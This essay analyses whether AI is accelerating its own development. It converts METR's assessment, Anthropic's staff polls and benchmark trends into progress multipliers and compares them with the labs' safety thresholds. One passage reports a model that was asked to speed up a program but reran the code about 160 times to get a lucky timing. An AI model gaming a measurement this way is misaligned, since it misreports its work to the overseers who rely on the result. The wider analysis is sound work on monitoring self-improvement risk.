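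The rule uses a table, or matrix, that records how strongly growth in each stock, such as algorithms or training chips, speeds up the growth of every other stock. The matrix's largest eigenvalue measures the strength of the whole network, and progress accelerates if it exceeds 1. For AI development, Cunningham and colleagues reduce the rule to a sum. The strengths of the core loop, the loop through training compute and data, and the loop through research compute must add up to more than 1. Loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration alone can therefore sustain it together.

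They have not estimated this version, but their figures allow a rough calculation for a single company. They report that AI companies' revenue is roughly tripling each year. If the frontier gains 14 ECI points a year and better models account for all the extra revenue, each point raises revenue by about 8%. With two thirds of research spending going to compute, the economic loops have a combined strength of about 0.85. Adding the core loop brings the total to 1.04 if its strength is 0.19, or 1.4 if its strength is 0.56.

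The 0.85 is probably too high, because revenue also grows as more customers adopt existing models, and because the calculation assumes that suppliers can provide more chips without raising prices. If better models cause only half the growth in revenue, the totals fall to about 0.6 and 1.0. These estimates are too uncertain to show that an acceleration has begun, but they suggest that the economic loops could matter as much as the core loop.

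They are also slower because companies must build data centres, which depend on public consent. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The loop through the wider economy seems weak so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

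An acceleration driven by revenue would raise the overall speedup much more than the progress multiplier, because the multiplier excludes growth in compute. A company could be part of such an acceleration with a progress multiplier of only 1.5.

### Delays and shared discoveries

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a closely related threshold by treating AI research like an epidemic. An infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case. In Burtsev's model, an improvement in AI grows over successive development cycles if

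χ × *a* / σ > 1.

Here *a* is how much a better AI could add to research productivity, χ is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, review and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. If half of the potential gain is lost in those steps, *a* must be more than twice σ for the feedback to sustain itself.

In the basic version of this model, adding staff or chips speeds up progress without changing the ratio. Fast progress is therefore not evidence of self-sustaining feedback, and a company that has just crossed the threshold may look no different from one that has not. Burtsev recommends measuring the gain and the growing difficulty over several generations of models, because the slope of benchmark scores cannot separate them.

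Cunningham and colleagues' core loop has no delay, whereas Burtsev includes the time an improvement takes to reach the next working system. If the ratio is 1.2 and a development cycle takes six months, a small lead needs at least 23 months to double, however many chips the company has. If the ratio is 2, it needs at least six months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly concludes that capabilities can head towards infinity at a finite date only if the time around the loop rapidly approaches zero. The paper also notes that faster-than-exponential growth need not head towards infinity at a finite date.

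A company stays above Burtsev's threshold only temporarily if research keeps getting harder. In a simple model with a fixed limit to progress, research is twice as hard halfway to the limit and five times as hard 80% of the way there. A company that starts with a ratio of 2.5, and whose gain from AI stays the same, falls below the threshold 60% of the way to the limit. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit and extend the acceleration.

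Several companies can also cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. The combined ratio is 1.1, so improvements that would die out within either company grow as they pass between them. Measurements inside one company could miss this growth. Burtsev's numbers are illustrations rather than estimates, and the model does not establish whether the industry has crossed the threshold.

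### Lambert's case for friction

AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to AI development but that friction will prevent a fast takeoff. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential.

His first reason is that AI can automate only a narrow kind of research. Agents do well at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful product, he says more than 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting it without damaging the model's other abilities. During his doctorate, people were very excited about software that would design AI models automatically, but it never changed his job.

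Lambert also expects little from adding more agents. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working in parallel, but few people can usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Similar agents tend to propose similar solutions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* similarly rejects the common assumption that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on the first GPT models. The paper therefore separates the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of work it can do on them.

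Lambert thinks people will keep deciding which projects get scarce chips, because no company is likely to let AI control billions of dollars' worth of research compute. He expects this to slow progress only slightly but considers it a real obstacle to a runaway feedback loop.

These arguments come from experience building models, and they fit the NanoGPT result. But Lambert does not estimate how much of the gain is lost to friction, which prevents self-sustaining acceleration only if the remaining gain falls below the threshold. The limit on how many agents a person can direct would also matter less if AI learned to set good research tasks, though Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem.

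### Must the loop be 5 to 10 times stronger?

Naam, a futurist and novelist, estimates that the loop would have to become roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' inputs can produce similar values. With labour weighted at one third and software efficiency tripling each year, a 4x gain for staff gives a strength of 0.19, and a 2x gain gives 0.09. If the 4x gain applied to all of research, less than a doubling of the loop's strength would make it self-sustaining.

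Naam also points to OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time, with little sign of improvement over the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding benchmark, by contrast, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take people three hours. Naam accepts the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable.

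This is good evidence that full automation was not close in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about the strength of the feedback loop. An AI that always needed human help could still sustain an acceleration if each new version raised human researchers' productivity enough.

Other critics share Naam's conclusion. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years. In both fields, he says, AI can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. His argument supports fast acceleration in narrow research skills more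 directly than in broad abilities.

Naam had also argued in September that there was no sign of faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since challenged that. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the change is clear only when unreleased models are included, which would explain why critics using public data missed it.

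If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The formula for steady growth then gives a loop strength of about 0.4, and the loop would have to be 2.4 times as strong to sustain an acceleration. METR's wider range for the speedup, 1.3x to 3x, gives strengths of about 0.2 to 0.6. The low end is consistent with Naam's estimate, and the whole range is below the threshold of 1 for a sustained acceleration. The formula could understate the loop's strength if its effects are still building up, or overstate it if the recent gains were a temporary burst. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check which explanation is right.

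## Speedups reported so far and the thresholds developers have set

Anthropic had probably passed a progress multiplier of 1.5 by October 2026 and may have been approaching 3. METR's assessment of the company implies a multiplier of a little over 2, with wide error bars. People at Anthropic have reported gains of 4x, 8x, 12x and 52x, but these figures describe individuals' output or the result of a single test, and they convert to much smaller multipliers or to none.

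### Productivity as people report it

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. When asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, respondents gave a median answer of 3x. METR also asked, in three different wordings, how much more the work was worth to the respondent, their team or its leaders, and the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x. METR had expected lower answers for value than for speed.

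Answers about value are closer to labour uplift than answers about speed, but they are still hard to convert into a progress multiplier. One question asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver last month's work, which is a serial measure. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire, which is a parallel measure. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies, because dividing work among people has costs, but found no clear difference. If respondents do not distinguish the two, it is unclear which exponent to apply. If 1.4x to 2x is treated as a parallel measure, Forethought's exponent of 0.3 gives a progress multiplier of 1.1 to 1.2. If it is treated as serial, Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 gives 1.2 to 1.5.

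The respondents put the value gain at 1.3x for March 2025 and expected 2.5x by March 2027. They are not a representative sample of AI researchers. More than a third were academics or doctoral students, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about its early 2025 study, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least 10x on two or more value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

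METR (2026) also estimated time savings from transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026. The savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x on the tasks they did with the agent. The study's author considers this a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and thinks the true gain was substantially lower, because saving time on those tasks does not increase a person's total output by the same factor.

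### Anthropic's staff polls

Anthropic's employees have reported larger gains with each generation of models. A forum post by wunan quotes a median of 2x and a mean above 3x from one of the company's earlier system cards, which report its tests of new models. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with it as without any AI. By October, users of the company's most capable internal model reported an average of 12x. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this as double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

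The March poll asked about projects people would have worked on anyway, so the reported 4x gain should include little of the low-value work that inflates estimates in other surveys. Anthropic still expects the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

According to Redwood Research, a literal 4x would mean that Anthropic is indifferent between having its AI systems and having every technical employee fit four hours of work into each hour without them. This serial uplift would make software progress about 2.1 times as fast, and overall progress 1.6 times as fast if software accounts for half of it. If the 4x is parallel, taking the square root alone gives speedups of 2x for software and 1.5x overall, while an exponent of 0.3 gives 1.5x and 1.3x. Redwood Research doubts the literal reading and guesses that the serial uplift is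 about 1.55x, which would make software progress only 1.3 times as fast.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic warns against treating doubled productivity as doubled progress. It expects that doubling the pace would take far more than twice the staff or twice the output per hour when other inputs are fixed and research is getting harder. The conversion rules lead to the same conclusion, since doubling overall progress through labour alone would require software progress to triple, which takes a serial uplift of about 7x or a parallel uplift of about 39x. The 4x is too small in either case, while the 12x from October would be enough if it were serial but not if it were parallel.

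METR did not rely on the 12x figure. According to Infobae, METR considered the answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort in informal Slack polls and because individual gains do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Anthropic gives one reason for this in *When AI builds itself*. Human review became a bottleneck once AI was writing much more code, and staff now have more ideas and prototypes than the company can pursue.

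### Lines of code and benchmark tasks

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa's conversion gives a speedup of about 1.8x for software progress and 1.4x overall, on the generous assumption that the additional code is as useful as the rest.

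The 52x figure comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every new model, in which Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52x by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and Anthropic says it should not be read as a real-world training speedup. It also cannot be converted into a progress multiplier, because it measures how good the final code is, not how quickly researchers make discoveries.

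Such tests used to help Anthropic rule out a large acceleration, because a model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to speed up research. Mythos Preview beat Anthropic's thresholds for top human performance on all of them, so passing them no longer distinguishes a useful assistant from a system that could transform research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update for METR by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that outside evaluators have the same difficulty with public models.

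Research judgement has been harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn during a session with Claude, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude can therefore catch some mistakes, but that ability falls far short of the research taste that the AI Futures Model requires for a 3x speedup.

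### The growth of benchmark scores

Another approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve and then ask how much of any acceleration is due to AI. Anthropic measures improvement with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores of earlier record-setting models and another to those of later ones, then divides the second slope by the first. The lines are based on only a few models, and few benchmarks are hard enough to score the newest models precisely.

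Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but attributed the gain to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Later cards reported more acceleration. According to thezvi, the estimates were at least 1.5x in the Claude Opus 5.5 card and about 1.7x in the Haiku 5.5 card. METR's estimate of 1.9x is higher because it also counts unreleased models, including three whose training runs finished between July and October.

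METR measured this acceleration against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4x. METR says the 1.4x result may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

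If AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, as METR guesses, it made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so the formula for overall speedup can be solved for the progress multiplier, which is 2.4 if software's usual share of progress is one half and 2.1 if it is two thirds. METR's wider range of 1.3x to 3x for the total acceleration gives multipliers from about 1.4 to 4.2. In that range, 1.5 is near the bottom and 3 is well inside, while 10 is far above it.

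The assumed software share matters more in this conversion than in the reverse one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* implies a share of about 19%, at which the same 1.7x would require a progress multiplier of nearly 5.

The baseline is also a problem, because METR compares Anthropic's pace with Anthropic's own past pace. AI was already giving some help before October 2025, so this method may understate AI's total contribution. If discoveries have become harder since then, that would also lower the estimate, while growth in staff and experiment compute would raise it.

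The table below uses an exponent of 0.3 for the low end of the self-reported figures and 0.55 for the high end. It assumes that software accounts for half of normal progress, and the first row also assumes that AI researchers gain as much as the people surveyed.

| Reported figure | Source of the figure | Progress multiplier | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x to 2x, value of work | METR, survey of 349 technical workers, early 2026 | 1.1x to 1.5x | 1.05x to 1.2x |
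| 1.55x, serial labour | Redwood Research, guess for Mythos Preview | 1.3x | 1.1x |
| 4x, output | Anthropic, poll of 130 staff, March 2026 | 1.5x to 2.1x | 1.3x to 1.6x |
| 8x, merged code per engineer | Anthropic, code records, second quarter of 2026 | 1.8x | 1.4x |
| 12x, productivity | The Indian Express, on Anthropic's Slack polls, October 2026 | 2.1x to 3.9x | 1.6x to 2.5x |
| 1.4x, growth of scores with all developers' models | Bot Mutiny, on METR's analysis | 1.6x | 1.3x |
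| 1.9x, growth of Anthropic's scores | thezvi, quoting METR's analysis | 2.4x | 1.7x |

METR's central estimate is higher than most forecasters expected. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026. In the AI Futures Model, Kokotajlo's August estimate of a 2x coding uplift corresponds to a progress multiplier of about 1.1. thezvi considers Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The converted multiplier of 2.4 does not clearly show this, since it lies between the scenario's 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027. The multiplier of 1.6 from the analysis of all developers' models is barely above the scenario's early 2026 figure.

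METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress over the following 12 months. But it had little confidence in that conclusion, and had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

### Where the developers' thresholds fall

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's safety measures to the abilities of its models. A model crosses the policy's threshold for automated research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which amounts to full automation. It also crosses the threshold if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, and Anthropic gives a doubling of the pace as an example. The company intends the second test to warn of a feedback loop in its early stages, before progress becomes extremely fast.

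Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of overall progress caused by AI, so a doubling that came from hiring more people or buying more chips would not count. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, reaching the threshold requires a progress multiplier of 3 if software accounts for half of overall progress, or 2.5 if it accounts for two thirds. Anthropic's "2x" is therefore close to the 3x reference speedup.

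OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the "High" level if it helped as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. If one assistant per researcher counts as twice the labour, that is a progress multiplier of only 1.2 to 1.4. The "Critical" level required either a superhuman research scientist or an improvement of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The second criterion is an overall speedup of 5x, and because new generations also benefit from more compute, it corresponds to a progress multiplier of 7 to 9, just below 10x. OpenAI also aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express, but that goal doesn't specify a speedup.

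Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, used a tripling of the pace of algorithmic progress to illustrate the lower of its two levels for AI research. That figure is already a software multiplier, so it needs no conversion. In 2025 the company dropped the number and referred instead to a substantial acceleration over historical rates.

| Threshold | Quantity | Baseline | Progress multiplier |
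|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dramatic acceleration | Overall speedup of about 2x, caused by AI | Earlier pace of progress | 2.5x to 3x |
| OpenAI, High (2025) | One engineer assistant per researcher | Researchers in 2024 | About 1.2x to 1.4x |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Overall speedup of 5x for several months | Progress in 2024 | 7x to 9x |
| Google DeepMind, lower level (2024) | Algorithmic progress at 3x | Not specified | 3x |

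### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because it did not seem close to replacing research staff. In one failure the company describes, the model was supposed to make a program faster but reran the same code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement. In a separate survey, only one of 18 employees considered the model a substitute for an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic also argued that a doubling would probably require an AI that could replace many senior researchers, or one with extreme skills in a few core areas of AI research.

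METR (2026) had criticised similar reasoning in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration well before full automation, and that Anthropic's staff survey was weak evidence. The company had also counted one missing answer as negative.

METR's later assessment supports the first criticism. METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people and makes few fully autonomous contributions, although it expected those to become more important soon. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. If METR is right about the pace, a company can nearly double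 its rate of progress with AI that is still far from replacing its researchers.

In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers at AI research. The card for Opus 5, a model of similar research ability, gives the same verdict on the threshold and reports no dramatic acceleration attributable to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

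The disagreement continued in November, when Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi argues that Anthropic had no basis for confidence after METR's estimate, which had appeared only days earlier. The estimate covers a newer internal model than Mythos 5.2, though the two are reasonably close in ability. Ajeya Cotra of METR also thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold, from her reading of the assessment and the policy. McCandlish promised that the company would release a report with its own analysis in the following weeks.

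METR's central estimates imply that AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, but the range runs from about 1.2x to 2.6x, so AI may or may not have doubled the pace. The result also depends heavily on the baseline. If AI had already made progress 16% faster between March 2024 and October 2025, its total contribution by October 2026 would be almost exactly 2x.
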